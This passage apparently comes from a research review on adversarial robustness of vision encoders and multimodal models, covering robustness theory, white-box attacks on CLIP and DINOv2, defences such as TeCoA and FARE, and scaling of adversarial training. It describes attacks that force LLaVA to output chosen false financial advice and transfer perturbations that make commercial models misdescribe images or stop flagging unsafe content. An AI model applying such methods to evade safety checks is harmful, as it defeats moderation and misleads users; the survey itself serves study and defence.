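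No published white-box test appears to cover the largest vision models without adversarial training, including the 7-billion-weight version of DINOv3 and Google's 22-billion-weight ViT-22B. Cools and colleagues tested their patch attack on only a Base-size DINOv3 model. There also appears to be no white-box comparison of SigLIP 2 models of different sizes. DINOv2-G, with 1.1 billion weights, is therefore the largest model without adversarial training for which there is direct white-box evidence.

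*DINOv3* (2025) reports how its large model handles distribution shift. The model beat DINOv2 by 10 points on artistic renditions and 13 on objects in unusual positions and settings, and had the best result of the compared models on corrupted images. DINOv2-G also led on such tests, but PGD still reduced it to 0.3%. The larger model probably wouldn't withstand the same attack either, but nobody seems to have published the result.

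### Why theory requires size

There is a mathematical argument that small models cannot be robust. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, study how steeply a function must change in order to fit its training data. They measure steepness by the Lipschitz constant L, the smallest number for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs, where ‖x − x′‖ is the Euclidean distance. If f returns 1 for an image and its sign decides the label, an attacker must move the image by at least 1/L to change the label. A small L therefore guarantees some robustness.

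Let n be the number of training examples, d the dimension of the inputs and p the number of weights. The labels contain random noise with variance σ². The theorem states that, with high probability, every function in the class with a mean squared training error below σ² by some margin m satisfies

L ≥ C · (m/σ) · √(nd/p)

where C hides constants and logarithmic factors. With about as many weights as examples, a network can fit the data, but L must be of the order of √d. Keeping L at a constant size while fitting the data takes about nd weights, which is d times as many. Quadrupling the number of weights halves the lower bound on L.

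The proof starts from a single smooth function. In high dimensions, many natural distributions satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a function with small L takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Such a function can hardly return 1 on half of the examples and −1 on the other half. The probability that it fits n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A class with p weights contains, after rounding, roughly e^p different functions, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The probability that any of them fits is then at most about

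exp(p − nd/L²)

This is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L², and rearranging gives the bound.

The argument needs three assumptions. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry or come from a mixture of distributions that do. The labels must contain noise, since otherwise even a small class might include a smooth function that fits them exactly. The weights must not be extremely large, and Bubeck and Sellke prove that the law can fail without this condition once a network has three layers.

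Later papers relax some of the conditions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) considers other input distributions. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses a case that the original proof left open. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers, among other things, networks with several outputs and training examples that depend on each other.

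Bubeck and Sellke give what they call a highly speculative estimate for ImageNet, which has 14 million images of about 200,000 pixel values each. They assume that the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude lower than the pixel count, because real photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible images. Multiplying the number of images by the effective dimension (nd), they estimate that a robust model needs at least 10 to 100 billion weights. The networks that researchers were then training to resist attacks on ImageNet had 0.1 to 1 billion, so robust models might not have existed yet simply because networks were too small.

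The estimate depends heavily on the dimension. Bubeck and Sellke also cite research that puts the effective dimension of ImageNet at about 40. With that value, nd is about 560 million, which is less than the number of parameters in DINOv2-G. Bubeck and Sellke doubt that such estimates carry over directly, because data squeezed into a small region behave as though they had more dimensions. So the theory doesn't give a reliable minimum size for a robust ImageNet model.

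Even a reliable threshold would give only a necessary condition. The theorem rules out small smooth functions that fit noisy data, but it doesn't guarantee that a large network will be smooth, and ordinary training doesn't directly favor a smooth fit over a steep one. The failure of DINOv2-G under PGD is therefore compatible with the theorem, whichever estimate of the threshold is right.

The bound also concerns quantities that attack tests do not measure. L is the model's steepest slope anywhere in the input space, while tests cover only the area around particular images. The theorem uses Euclidean distance and training error, whereas the usual tests limit the change to each pixel value and use new images. Bubeck and Sellke expect a similar law to hold when the change to each pixel value is limited, but have not proved it.

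In the formula, more training data counts against robustness. With the number of weights fixed, ten times as many examples raise the lower bound on L by a factor of about 3. This applies only if the network fits the larger set below its noise level, and Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training early could avoid the problem. Models trained on billions of web images may never fit them that closely, and DINOv2 did not learn from labels at all. The theorem therefore doesn't predict that more data makes such models less robust, but it also doesn't support the idea that more data alone makes them more robust.

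The bound does not favour transformers either. It depends on the number of weights and at most weakly on depth, regardless of whether the weights are in attention layers or convolutional filters.

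## CLIP and other large pretrained encoders under attack

In white-box tests, OpenAI's original CLIP models lose almost all their accuracy when the attacker can change each pixel value by one or two grey levels. CLIP learned from 400 million images paired with text, whereas the DINOv2 models that failed under PGD learned from images alone. It can also sort images into classes without any training on those classes. Its failure suggests that broad pretraining doesn't by itself make a model hard to attack, since CLIP should be one of the best places to see such an effect.

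### Learning from captions

CLIP has an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ, and both produce vectors in the same space. Its training method is contrastive learning, which, as Vatsa, Jain and Singh (2024), in *Adventures of Trustworthy Vision-Language Models*, describe it, moves matching images and texts together and mismatched ones apart. Take a batch of n images with captions t₁ to tₙ, and let s(x, t) be the cosine of the angle between φ(x) and ψ(t). The loss for image i is

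−log( exp(s(xᵢ, tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(xᵢ, tⱼ)/τ) )

where τ is a learned constant. The loss is small when the image is much closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. A second loss does the same for each caption against all the images.

The trained model can classify images by the same comparison, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a prompt tₖ for each class k, such as "a photo of a tabby cat", and CLIP picks the class with the largest cos(φ(x), ψ(tₖ)). The user can make a new classifier by writing a new list of prompts.

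*Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models* describes CLIP and a similar model, ALIGN, as consistently accurate across a range of data distributions when used zero-shot. A network trained only on ImageNet can rely on any pattern that separates the 1,000 classes in those photographs, even one that drawings of the same objects lack. CLIP had to match far more varied pictures to open-ended descriptions, so it was reasonable to hope that it relied less on fragile patterns and gave attackers less to exploit.

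*Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* (2023) reported some support for this hope. In a quick experiment with FGSM, ordinary CLIP did better than XCiT-L12, a transformer trained to resist attack. But FGSM takes only one step, and the paper notes that continuing the attack could change CLIP's decision to a chosen class.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was not robust to adversarial attacks or synthetic shifts. It also suggested that CLIP's good results on natural shifts, the original reason for optimism, might come partly from overlap between its training data and the test images.

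### White-box tests of the original models

Once its prompts are fixed, CLIP works as an ordinary classifier, and an attacker with the weights can compute gradients through its image encoder. In *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022) showed how vulnerable CLIP is to such attacks and proposed a form of adversarial fine-tuning called TeCoA. They reported that TeCoA raised robust accuracy by an average of 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

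Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, retested that model with a stronger attack. They ran the two gradient attacks from AutoAttack for 100 steps each, on 1,000 images per dataset. Besides ImageNet they used 13 datasets that played no part in the fine-tuning, including photographs of cars, flowers, satellite scenes and tissue samples. These are the results for ViT-B/32, where both fine-tuned versions had trained on attacks at 1/255:

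| Model and test images | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, ImageNet | 62.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Original CLIP, 13 other datasets | 64.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA by Mao and colleagues, ImageNet | 54.6% | 35.8% | 20.1% | 3.4% |
| TeCoA by Mao and colleagues, 13 other datasets | 50.3% | 38.2% | 27.1% | 9.8% |
| TeCoA retrained by Schlarmann and colleagues, ImageNet | 70.3% | 53.2% | 34.5% | 8.0% |
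| TeCoA retrained by Schlarmann and colleagues, 13 other datasets | 53.1% | 38.2% | 26.6% | 9.6% |

The original CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet fell to zero even when the attack could change each pixel by at most one grey level. In 2021, Benz and colleagues measured 2.5% accuracy at the same limit for a ViT-B/16 trained on labelled images, though they used a weaker attack and tested on different images. This rough comparison gives no sign that learning from captions improved robustness.

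A larger CLIP model did no better under attack. ViT-L/14 has an image encoder about 3.5 times as large, and its clean accuracy was higher, at 74.9% on ImageNet and 73.1% on the other datasets. At 2/255, it correctly classified one of the 14,000 images that Schlarmann and colleagues attacked, and at 4/255 it classified none correctly. Because both models' accuracy was at or near zero, these tests can't show whether the larger one is slightly more robust at a smaller radius.

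Silva and colleagues got similar results in 2025 when they attacked CLIP's ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 at a radius of 8/255. Three standard multi-step attacks reduced both models' zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet to 0%. FGSM, a one-step attack, left them with 6.7% and 10.2%, so a one-step test would have made CLIP look slightly robust even at this large radius. Accuracy stayed above 40% under two attacks that estimate gradients from queries, mostly because the search is much harder without the weights.

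There is less evidence on newer multimodal models. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) used PGD to attack the image inputs of two models that answer questions about pictures, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. Llama's accuracy fell by less, particularly at larger radii, but it was lower before the attack and so had less room to fall. The two models also differ in architecture, training method and amount of training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of any one of these.

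### Gains and costs of adversarial fine-tuning

TeCoA adversarially trains CLIP's image encoder with nearly the same loss as CLIP's original training, but with the 1,000 ImageNet class prompts in place of captions. The version by Mao and colleagues gained 35.8 points of robust accuracy on ImageNet at 1/255 and 37.9 points on the other datasets. It lost 7.6 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet and 13.8 on the others.

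Schlarmann and colleagues trained for two epochs with ten attack steps per image, whereas Mao and colleagues had used ten epochs with two steps. This and other changes raised accuracy at 1/255 on ImageNet, the source of the training classes, from 35.8% to 53.2%. They made no difference on the other datasets, which had unfamiliar classes.

Schlarmann and colleagues give two reasons for the loss of clean accuracy. First, TeCoA protects an image's position only relative to the ImageNet prompts, so the training can distort features that matter for other classes. Second, it depends only on the angle between vectors, not their length. Systems such as LLaVA use the full vectors, so a change in length can disrupt these systems even when CLIP's classifications stay the same.

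Their alternative, FARE, needs no labels or text. It trains the new encoder φ to minimise

max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖²

where φ₀ is the original encoder. The attacked image should produce nearly the same features as the clean image did in the original CLIP. They also proved that keeping the features close keeps the classifications close. For any text t, the cosine for an image changes by at most

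2‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖ / ‖φ₀(x)‖

so zero-shot scores can't move far if the features don't. The proof concerns the change between encoders on the same image and doesn't guarantee that the training will succeed.

These are the results for ViT-L/14, where the number after each method is the radius used in fine-tuning:

| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | Others, clean | Others, 2/255 | Others, 4/255 |
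|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 62.3% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 46.1% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 60.6% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 52.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE clearly preserved more clean accuracy on unfamiliar datasets, and TeCoA was more robust on ImageNet, whose labels it was trained on. FARE's half-point lead in the last column means little because it comes almost entirely from the two-class tissue dataset. The FARE model scored 50.0% there without an attack and 50.2% at both radii, which suggests that it assigned nearly every image to the same class. Without that dataset, the two models are tied at about 31%.

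Clean accuracy also fell much more on some datasets than on average. On satellite photographs, it fell from 62.6% to 18.3% with FARE at 4/255. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports that on ImageNet-A, the set of hard unmodified photographs, TeCoA and FARE at 4/255 lost about 50 and 45 points, respectively. The paper's own model, which was pretrained with adversarial examples throughout and on more varied data, roughly matched ordinary CLIP on clean images.

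Other methods still fine-tune the model but lose less clean accuracy. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds a loss term that keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original CLIP. Across 15 datasets, it improved on the previous best method by about 5 points in robust accuracy and 8.7 points in clean accuracy. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) replaces the short class prompts with detailed descriptions, and had the best robust accuracy on 12 of 16 datasets without losing clean accuracy.

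Schlarmann and colleagues' adversarial fine-tuning took about 0.2% as much computation as CLIP's pretraining, yet it raised accuracy on ImageNet images attacked at 2/255 from zero to between 46% and 62%. Pretraining alone had not made CLIP robust, but it probably contributed to the fine-tuned models' robustness, since they could also recognise attacked images from datasets not used in the fine-tuning.

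### One public encoder, many systems

Developers often build on an existing encoder without changing its weights. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two models that describe images and answer questions about them, both use CLIP's ViT-L/14. The rest of such a system may be secret, but anyone can download the encoder and compute its gradients. An attacker only needs to push the image's features far from where they should be, because everything after the encoder depends on them. The attacker doesn't have to choose a wrong answer for the final task.

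Silva and colleagues tested this with an attack that moves the features and also redirects the attention in the encoder's last layer. It uses no labels, captions or knowledge of the task. These are their results for the combined attack:

| Task and measure | Encoder | Radius | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classification, accuracy | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 8/255 | – | 0% |
| Caption search, correct caption missing from top ten | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 2/255 | – | 99.3% |
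| Image captioning, similarity to human captions | CLIP ViT-L, in BLIP-2 | 8/255 | 1.29 | 0.07 |
| Depth estimation, error | DINOv2-S | 8/255 | 0.49 | 1.46 |
| Labelling image regions, overlap with correct regions | DINOv2-S | 8/255 | 0.42 | 0.008 |

An attack designed for region labelling left an overlap of 0.010, so it was no more effective than the attack that ignored the task. On depth estimation, a task-specific attack was more effective, raising the error to 2.60. For depth, disturbing attention alone worked slightly better than the combined attack, while disturbing the features was more effective for classification and search.

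The attack depended on access to the target model's encoder. When Silva and colleagues made the adversarial images on CLIP's ViT-B/16 and tested them on a CLIP model with a CNN encoder, the correct caption was no longer ranked first for only 6.4% of images. On ALBEF, another image-text model, the figure was 2.4%. The best attack in that comparison, which also altered the text, reached only 11.2% on the CNN version.

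Adversarial images transfer much more easily between models that share an encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues made adversarial images on OpenFlamingo at 4/255 and gave them to LLaVA, which has a different language model but the same CLIP encoder. LLaVA's caption score fell from about 115 to 25.5. Images made on LLaVA lowered OpenFlamingo's score from about 80 to 8.3. When the researchers replaced the target's encoder with a FARE version, the scores returned to roughly normal. This shows that the images exploited the original encoder, but it is little evidence of how well the FARE version would resist an attacker who also has its weights.

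With full access to LLaVA, Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make it produce one of six chosen texts, such as false financial advice. They succeeded on all 150 attempts at 2/255, using 10,000 steps per image. With 500 steps, the success rate was only 59.3%, so an evaluator who stopped there could have concluded that LLaVA was partly robust. The versions with a FARE or TeCoA encoder fine-tuned at 4/255 never produced the chosen text, even under attacks at 4/255.

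Ordinary errors were harder to prevent. On a standard set of questions about images, LLaVA with the original encoder fell from 74.5% accuracy on clean images to 0.0% under attack at 4/255. With FARE, it fell from 68.3% to 30.5%. FARE lowered clean accuracy by about six points, and the model still lost more than half of its accuracy under attack.

Schlarmann and colleagues replaced LLaVA's encoder with one trained using FARE. They did not have to retrain anything else, because FARE had kept the new encoder's features close to the original ones. Belousov and colleagues write that adversarial training cannot be applied to PaliGemma's frozen SigLIP encoder without retraining the entire model, but the FARE approach might work there too, though Schlarmann and colleagues did not test it.

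Detectors of AI-generated images have the same weakness. In *Backbone is All You Need*, an attacker who knew only a detector's public encoder succeeded nearly as often as one who had the whole detector. The attacker did this by training a simple classifier on top of the encoder, using the same dataset as the detector. Disturbing the encoder's features directly, which uses no knowledge of the task, worked much less well.

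### Commercial models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading multimodal models secret, so attackers can only query those models or transfer perturbations made on other models. Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5 have public weights, but the attacks described below did not use them. Most of these models are presumably far larger than CLIP. If size gave broad protection, perturbations made on small public encoders should fail against them.

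In early 2025, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* that perturbations made on three public CLIP encoders had success rates above 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. The attacks aimed to make the model describe a picture the attacker had chosen instead of the one it was shown, which is harder than causing any error.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, reran that attack on newer models and compared it with their own, which starts from the same three encoders. They counted an attack as successful if the model's description of the altered image scored above 0.5 for similarity to its description of the chosen picture:

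| Model | Attack by Li and colleagues, 16/255 | New attack, 8/255 | New attack, 12/255 | New attack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 52.0% | 64.0% | 77.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 42.8% | 40.0% | 63.0% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 38.2% | 53.0% | 67.0% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 37.6% | 57.0% | 72.0% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 40.9% | 59.0% | 71.0% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5% | 25.0% | 67.0% | 79.7% |

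The 2025 attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 only 29.1% of the time, far below the 90% reported for its predecessors. The two studies may have scored success differently, which could explain some of the drop. But a better attack using the same small encoders raised the rate to 77.2%, so most of the apparent protection was specific to the older attack.

The new attack still succeeds more often at a larger radius, averaging 47.7% at 8/255 and 81.4% at 16/255, where people can often see the change. Nie and colleagues did not test below 8/255, so their results don't cover the very small perturbations used in the first comparisons of transformers and CNNs.

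Longer reasoning didn't reliably help either. Attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort. Nie and colleagues also altered violent, sexual and other unsafe images and asked models to flag them. GPT-5.5's detection rate fell from 76.3% to 9.1%, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 65.7% to 1.0%.

Newer models have since replaced all the OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba (Qwen) and Moonshot (Kimi) models in these tests. The latest of these studies, *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), shows GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 misdescribing altered pictures in their ordinary web interfaces, for example calling a panda a dog. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the attack succeeds. These three models also have successors.

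Comparisons within one model family come closer to isolating the effect of size. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tests an attack, made on ALBEF, that changes both an image and its caption so that a model misjudges whether the two match. The attack succeeded on 69.0% of pairs with GPT-4.1 Nano and 68.6% with the larger GPT-4.1 Mini. It succeeded less often on the GPT-5 models, at 32.9% for Nano and 47.4% for Mini. On the open Qwen2.5-VL models, it succeeded 64.7% of the time with 3 billion weights and 66.6% with 7 billion. The larger model was not meaningfully more robust in any of the three comparisons, though all of these models are small by commercial standards, and the GPT versions may differ in training as well as size.

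## What size adds once models are trained on attacks

Vision transformers of the same size can differ by more than 60 percentage points in accuracy under attack, depending on how they were trained. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, which has about 300 million weights in its image encoder, was trained on 400 million captioned images and had 0.0% accuracy on ImageNet under attacks with a radius of 4/255. Wang, Li and colleagues (*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, 2024) trained a ViT-L/16 on a different set of 400 million captioned images and attacked the images during training. Their model had 62.2% accuracy at the same radius.

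They used 20-step PGD, a weaker attack than the one CLIP faced, and trained on ImageNet itself. Neither difference explains the gap, since ordinary models trained on ImageNet also fall to about zero at 4/255. Once adversarial training raises accuracy above zero, the effects of size, data and architecture become measurable.

### From a million images to a billion

Adversarial training runs an attack at every training step, so training large models this way takes a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues reduced the compute needed by dividing the training into two stages. The long first stage uses images only 84 or 112 pixels wide and one or two attack steps. The short second stage uses images 224 pixels wide and three attack steps.

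In a trial on ViT-B/16, shrinking the first-stage images to 112 pixels cut that stage's computation by three quarters and lowered accuracy under PGD only from 54.5% to 52.5%. Leaving out the second stage lowered accuracy to 39.3%. For web images, which have captions instead of labels, the training used a loss like CLIP's and a pretrained text encoder.

These are their results at 4/255:

| Model | Training images | Images shown in first stage | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
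|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 256 million | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 256 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | 256 million | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k added | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k added | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21k added | 789 million | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | 400 million web images added | 2.56 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
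| ViT-H/14 | 1.3 billion web images added | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

When trained on ImageNet alone, the Huge model scored 2.4 points higher than the Base model but only 0.2 points higher than the Large model. More data and longer training added another 13.3 points to the Huge model's score. With ImageNet-21k added, its lead over the Large model also grew to 2.2 points, so larger models seem to need more data before their size helps much.

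Few of these rows differ in only one respect, and the gains between those that do are modest: 2.2 points from ViT-B to ViT-L, 1.4 points from the more varied images of ImageNet-21k, and 2.2 points from showing the model about three times as many images. Other comparisons mix several changes. In the first stage, the Huge models were trained with two attack steps instead of one, and those with added data were also trained on smaller images. The models in both rows with web images also used captions. Still, data clearly matters here, whereas Zimmerli and colleagues found almost no separate effect of data in their tests of distribution shift.

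The largest model, ViT-g/14, has about a billion weights. Trained on the 1.3 billion web images and ImageNet, it reached 83.9% accuracy on clean images and 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255. The best earlier model reached 59.6% under attack. A ViT-H/14 trained on the same data reached 69.8%, so the step up to ViT-g/14 added 1.2 percentage points and required about 60% more computation.

### A formula for the returns

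Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured these returns more systematically, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They trained eight WideResNets, which are ResNets with extra channels, ranging from 6 million to 316 million weights. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used image generators to make up to 100 million more, at seven levels of quality. They then fitted the loss of the trained networks with

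L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains no matter how large N and D become. B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones.

As N grows, the first term of the formula shrinks towards zero but the other two don't change, so increasing model size alone helps only up to a point. With good synthetic images, the best values of N and D both grew roughly with the square root of the computing budget. With ten times the computation, the number of weights and the number of images should therefore each roughly triple. With the poorest images, a larger share of the budget should go into weights, because extra bad images add little.

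By this formula, the previous record holder was too large for its training computation. It had 267 million weights and reached 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the same computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights on more images and reached 71.6%. Their best network, trained with more computation on 500 million samples, reached 73.7% under AutoAttack and 93.7% on clean images.

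The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with somewhat more than 10²¹ for the best network. This extrapolation spans almost nine orders of magnitude, so it could be far off, and a better training method would change the curve. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress depends more on better algorithms and architectures than on scale.

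*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reported that larger adversarially trained models do not gain robustness in proportion to their size. It contrasts this with ordinary training, where adding computation has worked much better.

### Attacked images that people also get wrong

The predicted ceiling may exist partly because the attack makes some images hard even for people to classify. AutoAttack fooled the best CIFAR-10 network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, and three members of the research team tried to classify those attacked images. Their accuracy averaged about 64%, 25 points lower than on the same images before the attack. If they had classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

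Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because, after the attack, they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people agreed on the same wrong answer. One attacked picture of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to the people who saw it. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and the estimated human accuracy to 96.5%.

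All three people worked on the project, and they examined only images that the network had misclassified, so removing invalid ones could only raise its score. The attack was aimed at the network, so 90.5% does not measure human robustness to attacks aimed at people. The finding does not explain why models without adversarial training fail, because those models fail on changes that leave the object easy to recognise. Earlier research, which Bartoldson and colleagues cite, found that adversarial images fool people more easily when they come from a network trained to resist attack.

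### Whether transformers or CNNs lead

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists the most robust public models. On CIFAR-10, a CNN by Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first with 73.7% accuracy under attack, while the best transformer has 57.6%. Much of that gap comes from training data. One WideResNet in the list has 57.1% without extra training images, about the same as the transformer, and 65.9% with them.

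On ImageNet, two versions of the transformer Swin-L lead with 59.7% and 59.6%, and the best single CNN, a ConvNeXt-L, has 58.5%. The list of downloadable models omits Wang and colleagues' ViT-g/14, which would be far ahead with 71.0%. The standings may also be out of date. In September 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the project's last code change as March 2025.

Networks trained with the same recipe usually have similar accuracy under attack. Liu and colleagues trained both Swin and ConvNeXt, and Swin led by 0.3 points at the Base size and 1.1 at the Large size. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.7 points, because the test uses 5,000 images. When Singh and colleagues gave ConvNeXt, a CNN, and ViT the same new first layers, ConvNeXt led by about 1.5 points at the Base size and by nearly the same amount among their smallest models. So the near-tie that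 Bai and colleagues found between DeiT-S and ResNet-50 roughly holds for larger and newer networks too.

In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the ranking of ViT and ConvNeXt changed with scale. When trained on ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B by 54.2% to 52.5% in accuracy under PGD. With 400 million web images added, ViT-L beat ConvNeXt-L by 62.2% to 58.5%. Transformers may therefore benefit more from very large datasets, but the two comparisons differ in model size as well as data, and Wang and colleagues chose their two-stage training recipe by testing it on a ViT. Swin could not easily use the recipe because its attention windows were too large for the shrunken images it trains on.

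For transformers, the training recipe has mattered about as much as size. A DeiT-S, which has 22 million weights, kept 36.6% accuracy under AutoAttack with the recipe by Bai and colleagues and 37.9% with the one from *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*. *MIMIR* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reached 46.2% with a ViT-S of the same size. Its method first hides 75% of the image tiles, attacks the visible ones, and trains the network to reconstruct the clean picture, then applies ordinary adversarial training for classification. Moving from ViT-S to ViT-B, which has four times as many weights, added about 8 points, roughly what MIMIR had gained over the light recipe. With the light recipe, the small, medium and large versions of XCiT, another kind of transformer, kept 41.8%, 45.2% and 47.6%.

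Training methods developed on CNNs can leave a transformer much less robust than it could be. Xu and colleagues used six of them to train a ViT-S on CIFAR-10 from random weights, and accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 5.3% to 26.2%. When they first pretrained the network with their own method, the same six gave between 24.6% and 53.2%.

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* proves that a simplified two-layer transformer, trained adversarially, can fit its training data almost perfectly and still resist attacks on new data, if the signal is strong enough and the perturbation is not too large. The proof assumes artificial data in which one tile carries the signal and the others are noise. Under moderate perturbations, the network's attention stays nearly uniform, which reduces the network to a linear model.

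### Attacks left out of the training

All the models below trained only on attacks that limit the change to each pixel value. The other two columns use limits the models did not train on, a Euclidean length of 2 and a sum of changes of 75, as in the earlier comparison of small networks. Liu and colleagues trained the plain ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B. Singh and colleagues trained the ViT-B and both networks with new first layers, and Wang and colleagues trained the ViT-g/14.

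| Model | Each pixel value, 4/255 | Euclidean length | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 55.8% | 44.7% | 21.2% |
| Swin-B | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B, new first layers | 56.3% | 49.4% | 23.6% |
| ViT-B | 50.3% | 52.1% | – |
| ConvNeXt-L, new first layers, 320-pixel images | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| ViT-g/14 | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

Transformers tend to do better against unfamiliar attacks than their results under the familiar one would suggest. Swin-B nearly ties with the plain ConvNeXt-B under the familiar attack but leads by about three points under each of the others. ViT-B is six points behind the modified ConvNeXt-B under the familiar attack but almost three points ahead under the Euclidean limit. Singh and colleagues likewise concluded that, among their own modified networks, ConvNeXt was the most robust to the kind of attack used in training and ViT generalised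 best to the others.

Image size affects these columns too. With images 224 pixels wide, the same ConvNeXt-L kept 57.7%, 47.0% and 22.2%. Singh and colleagues note that testing at a higher resolution makes models more robust, but some of this gain probably comes from how the attack budget is defined. A 320-pixel image has twice as many pixels, so a fixed total budget allows a smaller change to each one. A budget set per pixel value allows the same change at either size, and under that budget the gain was only 1.7 points. The last training images for ViT-g/14 were 336 pixels wide, so the closest comparison in the table is with the 320-pixel ConvNeXt-L, which ViT-g/14 still beats by about 12 to 14 points in every column.

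A larger attack radius removes much of the protection even when the kind of attack stays the same. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) reports a CIFAR-10 network that kept 56.2% accuracy under attack at 8/255, the usual training radius, but 23.1% at 16/255. A method designed for larger radii raised accuracy at 16/255 only to 26.6%.

Some multimodal models inherit the same dependence on radius from their encoders. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tests such models with several robust encoders, including two from the project by Wang and colleagues. In one set of tests, the model with the largest encoder scored 67.5 without an attack, 51.0 at 4/255 and 39.5 at 8/255. With the next smaller encoder, it scored 65.8, 51.2 and 35.3, so the extra size improved robustness only at the larger radius.

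Adversarial training can make a model worse at handling natural changes. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on images with dense artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while the three adversarially trained networks managed 22.0% to 38.8%. However, adversarial training does help on CIFAR-10 when results are averaged over many kinds of corruption.

### Computation and clean accuracy

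Bartoldson and colleagues report that a training step with ten attack steps per image, a common choice on CIFAR-10, takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The ViT-g/14 needed about 12 times the computation of the previous best ImageNet model. Wang and colleagues estimate that it would have needed about 250 times the previous model's computation if the first stage had not used small images and weak attacks.

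Fine-tuning an existing model takes far less compute than adversarial pretraining, as Schlarmann and colleagues showed with CLIP, but it usually lowers clean accuracy. *Double Visual Defense* avoids most of this loss by pretraining adversarially in three stages, increasing the image width from 112 to 336 pixels and the attack from two steps to four.

Scale has most visibly improved clean accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 in the RobustBench list has 76.5% clean accuracy on ImageNet, while two adversarially trained versions have 62.6% and 64.0%, a loss of more than 12 points. The adversarially trained ViT-g/14 has 83.9%. DINOv2-G, a model of about the same size without adversarial training, has 85.2% with a simple classifier on its features. These two models were trained on different images, so the gap of about one point is only a rough estimate of how much clean accuracy adversarial training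 still loses at this size.

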